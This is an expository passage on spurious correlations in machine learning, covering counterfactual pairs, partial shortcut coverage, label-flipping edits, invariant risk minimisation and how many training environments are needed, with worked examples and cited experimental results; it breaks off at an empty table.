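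The choice of r involves a trade-off. If r is too small, λₛ₊₁ stays in the bound, because the test environment can still shift along a spurious direction that the predictor is free to use. Bai and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed predictor that puts weight on a spurious direction, some test environments leave the stable features and labels as they were in training but push the predictor's error rate towards 100%. A predictor might happen to put no weight on the remaining spurious directions, but the constraint doesn't require this.

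If r is too large, the method deletes information the predictor needs, and in-domain error rises. On photographs of land and water birds, accuracy in the worst-performing group first rose with r and then fell. Average accuracy on data like the training set held steady for small r and began to drop at about 128 directions.

More pairs reduce the effect of noise. In a later analysis, Bai and colleagues show that when pairs are plentiful, the part of the bound due to misestimated directions shrinks in proportion to 1/√k for k pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many. They also construct problems in which the error shrinks this slowly. The analysis requires the clean differences to span the whole spurious space. If every pair varies length, more pairs give a better estimate of the length direction but none of the tone direction.

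The original guarantee assumes that a change of environment affects only non-ancestors of the label. A label's ancestors are the variables that cause it, directly or through other variables. In the school example, correctness is an ancestor of the intended grade, but length and tone are not. A new word limit that affected only length would satisfy the assumption, while an influx of weaker students would violate it because it would affect correctness. An answer and its counterpart might then deserve different grades.

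The later analysis relaxes this, requiring only that some linear summary of the features predicts the label in the same way in every environment. The distribution of that summary can change. A separate term in the bound covers the effect of such a change, which pairs do not directly reduce. Both versions of the theory assume that the spurious changes form a linear subspace of the network's features, which nobody can guarantee for real photographs or text.

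### Experiments with clean and imperfect pairs

Bai and colleagues ran a synthetic test designed to meet these assumptions. They generated inputs with 100 dimensions, 20 of them spurious, and applied a random rotation so that no single coordinate corresponded to a single factor. Twenty clean pairs were enough to reach the best achievable performance, as the theory predicts.

ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours, is a harder test. Colour predicts the label during training, but the relationship reverses at test time. Because some labels are deliberately wrong, a classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. Ordinary training on features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, gave 85.2% accuracy on data like the training set but 9.3% on the test set. With pairs that showed the same digit in both colours, the figures were 74.0% and 69.3%.

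The 11-point loss on familiar data is expected from a model that ignores colour, because colour helps there. The mismatch is therefore structural, and the counterfactual pairs supplied information that a held-out test could not.

Counterfactual pairs were not the only way to get that result. LISA, which blends selected training examples instead, also reached 69.3%. Good pairs were not sufficient either. MatchDG, which encourages the two members of a pair to have similar internal representations, reached only 18.1% with clean pairs when Bai and colleagues tuned it on data like the training set, but 67.2% when they tuned it on data like the test set.

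The experiment also shows that a factor is not the same thing as a dimension. Colour is one factor with two values, yet 32 pairs were too few to stop the classifier from using it. Accuracy on familiar data stayed above 75%, which is possible only with the help of colour. Performance was much better with 128 or 256 pairs. Presumably recolouring a 3 changes the pretrained features somewhat differently from recolouring an 8, so colour occupies several dimensions, and noise makes each of them harder to estimate.

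The benefit was smaller on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the water birds in the training set appear against water and 95% of the land birds against land. Bai and colleagues made 240 pairs by replacing the background behind a bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 78.1% to 81.2%, while average accuracy on familiar data fell from 88.5% to 86.4%. When they used random pairs of photographs instead, worst-group accuracy was 26.9%, far below that of ordinary training without pairs. Random pairs differ in the bird as well as the background, so the method removes information about both, much like the bad length pair that left only the tone grader.

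Later experiments on the same kind of data, with a different training set-up and ten random seeds, showed a larger gain in worst-group accuracy, from 52.7% to 70.1%. But the gain depended heavily on the training method the pairs were added to. GroupDRO, which concentrates on whichever labelled group has the highest error, already reached 79.8% without the pairs, and adding them raised this only to 81.9%. Across eight training methods and two datasets, the truncated method had higher average accuracy than prediction consistency in 15 of 16 comparisons. In a separate test with artificial noise, the penalty was competitive when pairs were scarce, but at 4,096 pairs it reached 71.4%, compared with 80.0% for the truncated method.

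Pairs can also help nonlinear networks, where the theory no longer applies. In one test, Bai and colleagues trained an image network on digits rotated by 0° and 45°, penalized it for treating the two versions of a digit differently, and tested it at 90°. Accuracy at 90° was 83.3%, compared with 60.5% for ordinary training, but below the 99.9% reached at the training rotations. Rotation was the right factor to vary, but the pairs covered only two angles, and counterfactual invariance requires equal outputs at every angle.

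### Two spurious factors at once

The most direct test of the limit on coverage uses UrbanCars, an image set in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car during training. Bai and colleagues made pairs that changed only the background and pairs that changed only the object, and varied the mix while keeping the total at 256. The table gives accuracy when one spurious factor no longer matches the label but the other does, and accuracy in the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object.

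| Pairs used | Background shifts | Object shifts | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| 256 object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

Each kind of pair helped most with the factor it varied. Replacing half of the background pairs with object pairs raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points while the total number of pairs stayed the same, so the gain came from coverage rather than quantity. The improvement was smaller when Bai and colleagues chose settings such as r using validation data that resembled the training set. The full improvement therefore required both the pairs and some examples in which the spurious factors disagreed with the label.

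Training with background pairs alone also reduced accuracy when the object shifted, to 68.4% from the 76.0% that ordinary training achieved with no pairs.

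## When covering some factors makes a model worse

Accuracy on UrbanCars fell when the object shifted. A regression with three features produces the same effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to photographs.

Suppose a grader estimates the quality y of an answer, where y has mean 0 and variance 1, from three measurements: correctness, length and tone. Each measurement equals y plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise has variance 1 for correctness and 0.5 each for length and tone, so in the training data the two spurious features, length and tone, track quality more closely than the core feature, correctness.

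With unlimited data, least squares gives each feature

weight = precision / (1 + sum of the precisions in use),

where a feature's precision is 1 divided by its noise variance. The precisions here are 1, 2 and 2, so the weights on correctness, length and tone are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. Now the designer adds length pairs, whose constraint θᵀδ = 0 forces the length weight to zero. The denominator falls from 5 + 1 to 3 + 1, and the weights become 1/4, 0 and 1/2.

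Say that a factor shifts if it becomes independent of y while keeping its variance, as if someone had shuffled the tone scores among the answers. The grader's mean squared error is then:

| What shifts | Nothing covered | Length covered | Both covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Length | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tone | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Length and tone | 1.06 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

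The length pairs halve the error when length shifts but double it to 1.0 when tone shifts. A grader that gave everyone the average mark would also have an error of 1.0.

Reliance moves to tone because length and tone both carry information about y. Least squares adjusts each weight until its feature is uncorrelated with the remaining error. Removing length leaves more of y unexplained. Tone is correlated with the unexplained part, and the length pairs don't constrain the tone weight, so it rises. The correctness weight rises too, by half, but tone is less noisy and still gets twice as much weight as correctness. If the three features were uncorrelated with one another, removing length would not change the other two weights.

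Most of the damage comes from losing the length score, and the heavier tone weight accounts for the rest. Before the designer added the pairs, an accurate length score partly made up for a misleading tone score. If we delete length and leave the other weights at 1/6 and 1/3, the error under a tone shift already rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

Covering both factors gives an error of 0.5 in every row. This is worse than using no pairs if nothing shifts, the same if one factor shifts, and better only if both shift.

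### Photographs with two shortcuts

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. The background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of the images. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was 97.6% accurate on images like those in the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were.

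The team then tried four methods that use labels for a shortcut, mostly to reweight or resample the training images so that the shortcut stops predicting the answer. These methods have the same aim as training on counterfactual pairs but don't use such pairs. When a method had labels for only one of the two shortcuts, it enlarged the accuracy gap for the other in all eight combinations of method and labelled shortcut.

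In the most extreme case, equalising the groups by object removed the object gap but increased the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. This method discards about 90% of the images, which may explain some of the increase. But GroupDRO, which keeps all the images, still doubled the background gap to 31.4 points. When given labels for both shortcuts, all four methods reduced both gaps, though their accuracy on familiar images fell to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

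Guessing the labels didn't solve the problem. A method called Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then retrains with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. When the first model was trained for one pass through the data, it mostly learned the background, and retraining cut the background gap to 8.1 points but raised the object gap to 13.3. When it was trained for two passes, it relied more on the object, and retraining left a background gap of 23.3 points and an object gap of 5.3.

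Li and colleagues got better results by training a separate final layer on each kind of edited image, plus a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. This reduced the gaps to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both together. The method requires the designer to name both shortcuts in advance.

Their evidence from ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photographs, is weaker. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark, so classifiers learn to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark to the test photographs raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. The increase was 36 points for a classifier trained on images repainted in different artistic styles to reduce reliance on texture. They suggest that repainting leaves the watermark visible or even makes it stand out more. But ImageNet has only 50 test photographs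 of cartons, so the six-point difference is only three photographs.

### Greater reliance or lost support?

Li and colleagues describe their results as mitigating one shortcut and amplifying reliance on another. However, an accuracy gap can widen without any change in reliance. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this for a classifier whose factors are independent of one another given the label. If a factor agrees with the label with probability ρ, logistic regression on unlimited data adds log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the score when the factor points towards a pass and subtracts it otherwise. Covering a factor sets its contribution to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

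Suppose that correctness agrees with the recorded grade for 80% of the training answers, and length and tone each agree with it for 90%. Correctness then contributes log 4 ≈ 1.4 to the score, and length and tone contribute log 9 ≈ 2.2 each. A correct answer that is long but hesitant scores 1.4 + 2.2 − 2.2 = 1.4, so it passes. After the designer covers length, tone still subtracts 2.2 but length no longer offsets it, so the same answer scores 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8 and fails.

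In general, covering a factor turns a correct decision into an error when the factor favored the correct decision and contributed at least as much as the margin before covering. When every spurious factor favors the wrong decision, covering one can only help, so accuracy on the worst combination never falls as coverage grows. For example, a correct, short, hesitant answer scores −3.0 with nothing covered, −0.8 with length covered and 1.4 with both factors covered.

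Full coverage is not always necessary. If correctness matched 95% of the grades, its contribution would be 2.9, which is enough to outweigh tone, so covering length alone would be sufficient.

Alavi used AI tools to formulate the theorems and draft the proofs, but this result follows from a standard formula for combining independent evidence and is easy to check by hand. The guarantee about the worst combination does not extend to squared error. In the Gaussian example, if tone's noise variance is 0.25 instead of 0.5, covering length raises the error from 1.19 to 1.28 when both factors shift.

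Alavi also tested the predictions on photographs of land and water birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was mismatched. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was mismatched. Accuracy in the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered and to 85.8% with the watermark covered. Covering both raised it to 98.2%.

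The losses can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. In a cat-versus-dog classification task with eight artificial shortcuts, covering four of them reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only uncovered shortcuts were mismatched.

The UrbanCars results fit the same pattern. All eight methods with labels for one shortcut did better than ordinary training on the worst group, where both shortcuts were mismatched, in one case reaching about 70% instead of 29%. A developer who looked only at that group would conclude that partial coverage had worked, even though the results for the uncovered shortcut alone suggest that it backfired.

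### A length penalty in a language model

There is less evidence of this kind for current language models. The closest counterpart to the image studies uses a penalty on length instead of counterfactual pairs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using scores from a reward model. To discourage long answers, they lowered each score by an amount proportional to the answer's length. They did four training runs each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty.

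As the penalty increased from zero to its strongest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments). The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

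This differs from the Gaussian example, where the grader itself puts more weight on tone. Here the reward model still relied on confidence as before, but the penalty changed which answers earned the highest total. Hedging adds words, so the penalty counted against it. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out a fact, so overconfidence may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and it found no significant change in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

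Confidence is probably not the only alternative. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are also sensitive to the writing styles of particular model families, and it mitigates only some of the biases it examines. Lamparth and colleagues separately analysed eight language models' responses to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers judged them at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. Pressure towards shorter answers could therefore also favour agreement, although the experiment with the penalty did not detect this.

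A test that measures only the targeted bias will miss such a substitution. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the general point that avoiding a known shortcut doesn't establish that a model uses the right features. Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result for reward models. Even if an evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in a fixed test set, the same test results are compatible with a successful correction, a substitution or an overcorrection, depending on the language model that developers then train. To tell these apart, developers have to examine the trained model's answers and measure other features as well as length. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they reviewed reported enough to do this.

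### When an edit flips the label

Label-flipping pairs can suppress spurious factors that nobody has listed. In the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected, an editor who turned a negative horror review into a positive one did not change the genre. The word "horror" then appeared once with each label, so it no longer predicted the sentiment.

Kaushik and colleagues also applied the method to natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier given only the hypotheses labeled 69% of the original examples correctly, so the wording of the hypothesis often indicated the label. The team asked workers to edit only the premise in some examples and only the hypothesis in others. When the classifier was trained on the hypotheses from the combined data, it did little better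 than chance.

The same mechanism can make a model stop relying on core factors. If an editor flips the label by changing one core factor and leaves another alone, the unchanged factor also appears with both labels. Label-flipping pairs can therefore reduce reliance on the factors they don't vary, whereas label-preserving pairs can increase it.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Nitish Joshi and He He analyze this for a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core features have mean yμᵣ and the spurious features have mean yμₛ, with independent Gaussian noise added to each. The core features keep this relationship with the label in new data, but the spurious ones may not. A least-squares predictor trained on the original data uses both.

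An edit adds a vector to an example and reverses its label. The best edit moves the core features by −2yμᵣ, which takes them from the average for one label to the average for the other, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. After training on the originals and the edited copies, the predictor gives the spurious features zero weight and the core features the same weights as an ideal predictor that uses only the core features.

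Suppose the core features form two groups, with means yμ₁ and yμ₂, and editors change only the first group. In the combined data, the second group is uncorrelated with the label, like the spurious features, so the predictor doesn't use it either.

Joshi and He ask when this is worse than having no edits at all. They set the noise variance to 1 and the lengths of μᵣ and μₛ to 1, and write the share of the core signal that the edits cover as a = ‖μ₁‖². They measure error as the mean squared difference from the ideal predictor's output, on test data where the spurious features carry no information about the label. Training without edits gives an error of 1/6. Their Proposition 1 states that incomplete edits give a larger error if

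a < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

The proof contains a mistake, though. The two groups of core features are correlated because both depend on the label, and the calculation omits the covariance between them. Including it gives

error = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

which exceeds 1/6 only when a < 1/2. Edits that cover a quarter of the core signal produce an error of 0.30, nearly double the error without edits, but edits that cover three quarters reduce it to about 0.07. The argument that incomplete edits can do harm survives, but in this model covering half of the core signal is enough to break even, not about three quarters.

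### Tests on unfamiliar edits

Real text doesn't come with a list of core features, so Joshi and He sorted the edits from Kaushik and colleagues by type. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on one type at a time, using 700 original inference examples and their 700 edited versions. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives accuracy on several types of edit, averaged over five random seeds.

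| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Quantifiers | Negations | Deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

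Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by 4 points but reduced it on negations by 14. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because the negation test had only 80 examples. But training on insertions also hurt performance on word swaps, phrase replacements and quantifiers. It helped with deletions, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements transferred better than training on the other types, which Joshi and He attribute to the category being broad.

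Using more types of edit helped even when the amount of data stayed fixed. Joshi and He started with only insertions and added one type at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy rose on MultiNLI, an inference dataset drawn from other kinds of text.

Collecting more edits of the usual kinds was less useful. Edited data gave better results on MultiNLI than unedited data up to about 2,000 examples, but beyond that the unedited data did better. One likely reason is that editors keep making the same sorts of changes. In the full inference dataset, 2,760 of the edits were phrase replacements and only 200 were negations.

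Using several editors should add some variety, since they do not always change the same words. When two workers revised the same film review for Kaushik and colleagues, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. Each edit therefore covered only some of the words that could have changed the sentiment.

Edits also strengthened an existing shortcut in the inference data, where hypotheses with words such as "not" were already more likely to be contradictions. Joshi and He tested the models on hypotheses with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" added. Accuracy was 57.5% after training on unedited data and 49.6% after training on edited data. Accuracy also fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on ordinary hypotheses that contained a negation but were not contradictions.

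### When counterfactual pairs help

The harm from narrow edits depends on how much of the training data they make up. In the experiments above, half of the examples were edited. Joshi and He repeated the test with 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edited. The model trained with insertions then matched or slightly exceeded the unedited baseline on every type of edit, including negations. The unedited examples presumably gave the model enough evidence about the other core features to keep it from relying too heavily on the edited ones.

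Counterfactual examples also produced large benefits in their tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Of the 9,427 training examples, 683 were counterfactual. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on phrase replacements from 69.0% to 80.8% and on quantifiers from 61.0% to 70.8%, even though the model had not trained on either type. Training on negations helped less and slightly reduced accuracy on word swaps and phrase replacements.

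Broader edits can also improve results on new sources of text. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews instead of making the smallest change that would flip the sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on minimal edits written by people. A looser rewrite changes more of the words that express an opinion, which may be why it covers more core factors, but it gives less control over what else changes.

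In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) sought variety more deliberately. They used a text generator that could make eight types of edit and favoured edits whose labels were uncertain. People labelled about 10% of the edits, and a second classifier trained on those labels predicted whether each remaining edit had changed the original label. Accuracy on counterfactual test examples improved by 18% to 20%, about as much as when people labelled every edit. Those tests used the same generator as the training data, so they are weak evidence of how the classifier handles unfamiliar edits. The team also found 14% to 21% fewer errors on six datasets from outside the training domain, which is better evidence that the benefit extends to new data.

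Label-preserving rewrites have had a similar benefit in language. In one of Alavi's experiments, a model trained on ordinary inference examples scored 59.0% on HANS, a test that penalises models for treating shared words as evidence that one sentence implies another. Training on all 12 families of rewrite raised the score to 64.7%. Three methods that selected which rewrites to use scored between 62.3% and 62.8%.

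## Learning invariance from several environments

Comparing environments spares the designer from deciding what to edit, as making counterfactual pairs requires. If length predicts the grade strongly at one school and weakly at another, a training procedure can stop the model from relying on length even though nobody listed it as spurious. The procedure needs each answer labeled by school, although some later methods try to infer the labels.

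The model in which X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂ shows how the comparison works. Let X₁ have variance v, let Y equal X₁ plus noise of variance v, and let X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 1. Arjovsky and colleagues set v to 10 in one environment and 20 in another. Least squares then gives these weights for predicting Y:

| Inputs used | v = 10 | v = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
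| Both | 0.09 on X₁, 0.91 on X₂ | 0.05 on X₁, 0.95 on X₂ |

Only the predictor that uses X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. Training on the pooled data would not find it, because X₂ predicts Y far more accurately in both. Minimising the error in the worse environment would not find it either, because Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, this is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors.

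### The invariant risk minimisation objective

Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits the predictor into a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w that acts on it. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment.

A representation that keeps X₂ breaks the constraint in the example, since the best weights differ between the environments.

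The constraint is hard to enforce because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues train a single predictor f to minimise

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)²],

where w is now just a number that multiplies the output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero when no small rescaling of the output would reduce the error in that environment. If f = 0.96·X₂, the best multiplier is 0.992 in the first environment and 1.016 in the second, so the penalty is positive.

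We can check that two environments are enough here. For the predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the slope is zero when

a + 2b = a² + 2ab + 2b² + b²/v.

This equation has to hold for both v = 10 and v = 20. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b²/10 = b²/20, so b = 0 and a is either 1 or 0. The solution a = 0 ignores the input and has a larger error, so we are left with the predictor that uses X₁ alone. The argument still works if X₂ consists of ten features, each equal to Y plus its own noise, because b² in the last term becomes a sum of ten squares. So the number of environments doesn't always have to grow with the number of spurious features.

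Arjovsky and colleagues claim, based on experiments, that two environments are often sufficient. Their theorem for linear problems is more demanding. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r, roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments are enough for invariance in training to carry over to all environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

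The main nonlinear experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) used ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits on which a model that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour disagreed with the label for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a model given only grey images. But colour is the only spurious factor in this problem.

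Even with one spurious feature, two environments can be misleading. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Y has variance 1 and X₂ equals sY plus noise of variance 1. The best weight for predicting Y from X₂ alone is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 both in an environment with s = ½ and in one with s = 2. X₂ therefore looks invariant across these two environments, although the weight would be 0.5 in a third with s = 1. Training error doesn't distinguish X₂ from the true cause X₁ either, since both have an average squared error of 0.5. Theorems in this area exclude such coincidences by assumption, usually on the grounds that they would almost never occur if the parameters were drawn at random.

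Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical form of IRM can miss natural invariances in very simple problems and generalise worse than ordinary training. They attribute this to the gap between the practical form and the full objective. They also find that IRM is extremely sensitive to sampling error.

### When spurious dimensions outnumber the differences

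*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) determines how many environments IRM needs in a model much like Joshi and He's model of edited text. The average of every feature changes sign with the label. The core features have the same averages and noise in every environment, while the averages and noise of the spurious features vary. The predictor's input is a linear mixture of all the features, and it is trained on unlimited data from each environment.

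Let dₛ be the number of spurious dimensions and E the number of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the best predictor that uses only core features is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if E > dₛ, apart from degenerate cases. When E ≤ dₛ, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower training error.

An example with two schools and two spurious features is enough to show why. Suppose half the answers pass, and correctness, length and tone are each measured with noise of variance 1. The averages below are for passing answers, and failing answers have the same averages with the opposite sign.

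| School | Correctness | Length | Tone | Length + tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Length and tone each predict the grade differently at the two schools, but their sum predicts it exactly the same way at both. IRM therefore doesn't penalize a grader for using the sum, and using it lowers the error term. A grader that uses only correctness is 84.1% accurate, while one that also uses the sum reaches 92.8%. At a new school where long, confident answers tend to fail by the same margins, the accuracy of the grader that uses the sum drops to 46.6%.

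A grader can even ignore correctness and use only the sum, which gives 85.6% accuracy at schools A and B, slightly better than correctness alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are no more environments than spurious dimensions and the spurious signal is strong enough.

A third school where length and tone both average 1 would show that their sum is not invariant, because the sum would average 2 there. Like the difference vector of a counterfactual pair, the difference between two schools' averages rules out reliance along one direction. E environments give at most E − 1 independent differences, so ruling out dₛ directions takes at least dₛ + 1 environments.

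In this example the limit applies to every method, because the noise is the same at both schools and nothing in the data distinguishes the sum from a core feature. A developer would need further information to reject the sum. In other cases the limit applies only to IRM, because the environments differ in ways that its objective does not use.

Nonlinear predictors can escape the constraint more easily. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that ignores the spurious features on inputs near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. In high dimensions, it is almost indistinguishable from the intended predictor during training, and its IRM penalty is close to zero. It behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in an environment far enough from the training ones, and gets nearly every answer wrong there if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues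 prove that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Training on the whole range of possible environments would rule it out, but they argue that ordinary training would then do just as well.

### How the assumptions change the count

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the differences between environments directly. Their method for two classes, ISR-Mean, has three steps:

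1. Compute the average input among the positive examples in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ.
3. Remove those directions from every input and train an ordinary linear classifier on what remains.

In the same linear model, dₛ + 1 environments are enough for ISR-Mean, provided their averages differ in dₛ independent directions. This is the same number as for IRM, but ISR-Mean avoids IRM's difficult optimisation. It removes the spurious directions as a group, without identifying which is length and which is tone.

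With more classes, fewer environments can be enough. Each environment supplies k averages for k classes instead of one, so E environments supply up to k(E − 1) differences. The number of environments needed falls to ⌈dₛ/k⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 20 spurious dimensions and 10 classes, three environments give the required 10 × 2 = 20 differences, whereas the two-class method needs 21 environments.

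This saving depends on the classes shifting in different directions. If a new environment changes the spurious features of every class in the same way, as a new camera might tint every photograph, the extra classes add no new directions and the requirement returns to 21 environments. In the two-class model, the averages for the two labels are mirror images, so the second class also adds no new directions. Without this symmetry, 20 spurious dimensions would require only 11 environments.

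Wang and colleagues' method needs only two environments if the spurious features are noisier in one than in the other. Subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from the other's cancels the contribution of the core features, whose noise is the same in both, and reveals every spurious direction at once. Even with infinite data, this works only because, in their model, all the spurious features in an environment have the same noise variance and the core noise doesn't change between environments. With finite data, the method becomes unreliable when the spurious noise levels in the two environments are close.

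In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) assume that the covariances of the spurious features contain a random component that varies between environments. Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups. For the first group, it finds the largest set of directions in which the features have the same covariance, given the label, in every environment in that group. It keeps only those directions and repeats the process with the next group. A combination of spurious features may match within one group by chance, but it is unlikely to match again in a new group.

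Each round removes about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of dₛ. Chen and colleagues prove that IRM can still fail in this model when E ≤ dₛ. In their simulations with 32 spurious dimensions and 3 to 15 environments, the algorithm had the highest test accuracy of the methods they compared.

| Method | Sufficient number of environments | For dₛ = 20 | What has to differ between environments |
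| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRM, two classes | dₛ + 1 | 21 | Average spurious features |
| ISR-Mean, two classes | dₛ + 1 | 21 | Average spurious features |
| ISR-Multiclass, k classes | ⌈dₛ/k⌉ + 1 | 3 if k = 10 | Averages, in different directions for different classes |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 | Amount of spurious noise |
| Iterative feature matching | Grows with log dₛ | No exact figure | Spurious covariances, partly at random |

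The logarithmic result gives no figure for 20 dimensions because the theorem specifies the number of environments per round only up to a constant and logarithmic factors. All these counts assume linear mixtures. Wang and colleagues apply their methods to features from trained neural networks and report better worst-case accuracy on several real datasets, but the guarantees do not cover that use.

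### Diversity and sample size

Counting environments says little about how much they differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear model in which the spurious features in environment e equal μₑY plus noise. The vector μₑ describes how strongly each spurious feature follows the label in that environment. They collect the differences in an environment-difference matrix,

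F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of environments. If F has rank dₛ, then every spurious direction changes between some pair of environments, and the core features are identifiable except in degenerate cases.

For length and tone at schools A and B, the same formula gives a matrix with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, 1), the sum that IRM failed to reject. Adding the third school changes the eigenvalues to 0.75 and 0.25, so F has full rank.

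Full rank requires at least dₛ + 1 environments, but it is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer environments can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. Their simulations appear to include such a case, with 4 core features, 16 spurious ones and only four environments. The rank condition would call for 17 environments, but one method picked out the core features perfectly when the environments differed enough. The simulated features were separate coordinates, so the method only had to choose among them, not consider every possible combination. Similarly, in the school example, a developer who knew that length and tone were separate factors could reject each after seeing two schools.

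Some diversity is still necessary. Zhou and colleagues prove that if μₑ is the same in every environment, the core features cannot be identified in this model, however large the sample is. For example, a thousand schools that all reward length and tone to the same degree would be no better than one school for identifying the core features.

Between these extremes, the amount of diversity determines how much data a method needs. Let q be the number of core dimensions, and let γ measure the largest difference between environments in the average value of any one spurious feature, given the core features. The critical sample size per environment is then

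n* = C × q·dₛ / (E·γ²),

where C depends on the noise and on how evenly the differences are spread. With fewer than n*/2 examples per environment, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the core directions. Above 2n*, some method can, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Halving γ quadruples the data required. Doubling the number of environments while keeping the same diversity halves n*, but the total data required across all environments stays the same. The result also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least a constant times γ². At schools A and B, length and tone each differ by 0.5, yet the smallest eigenvalue is zero, so no amount of data would be enough. The formula therefore applies only when F has full rank, which requires at least dₛ + 1 environments.

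### Low and high diversity on image datasets

Zhou and colleagues also compared low and high diversity on ColoredMNIST, the Waterbirds photographs and CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits in which gender is a spurious clue to blond hair. Each entry gives accuracy in the worst-performing group, with low diversity first.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | GroupDRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
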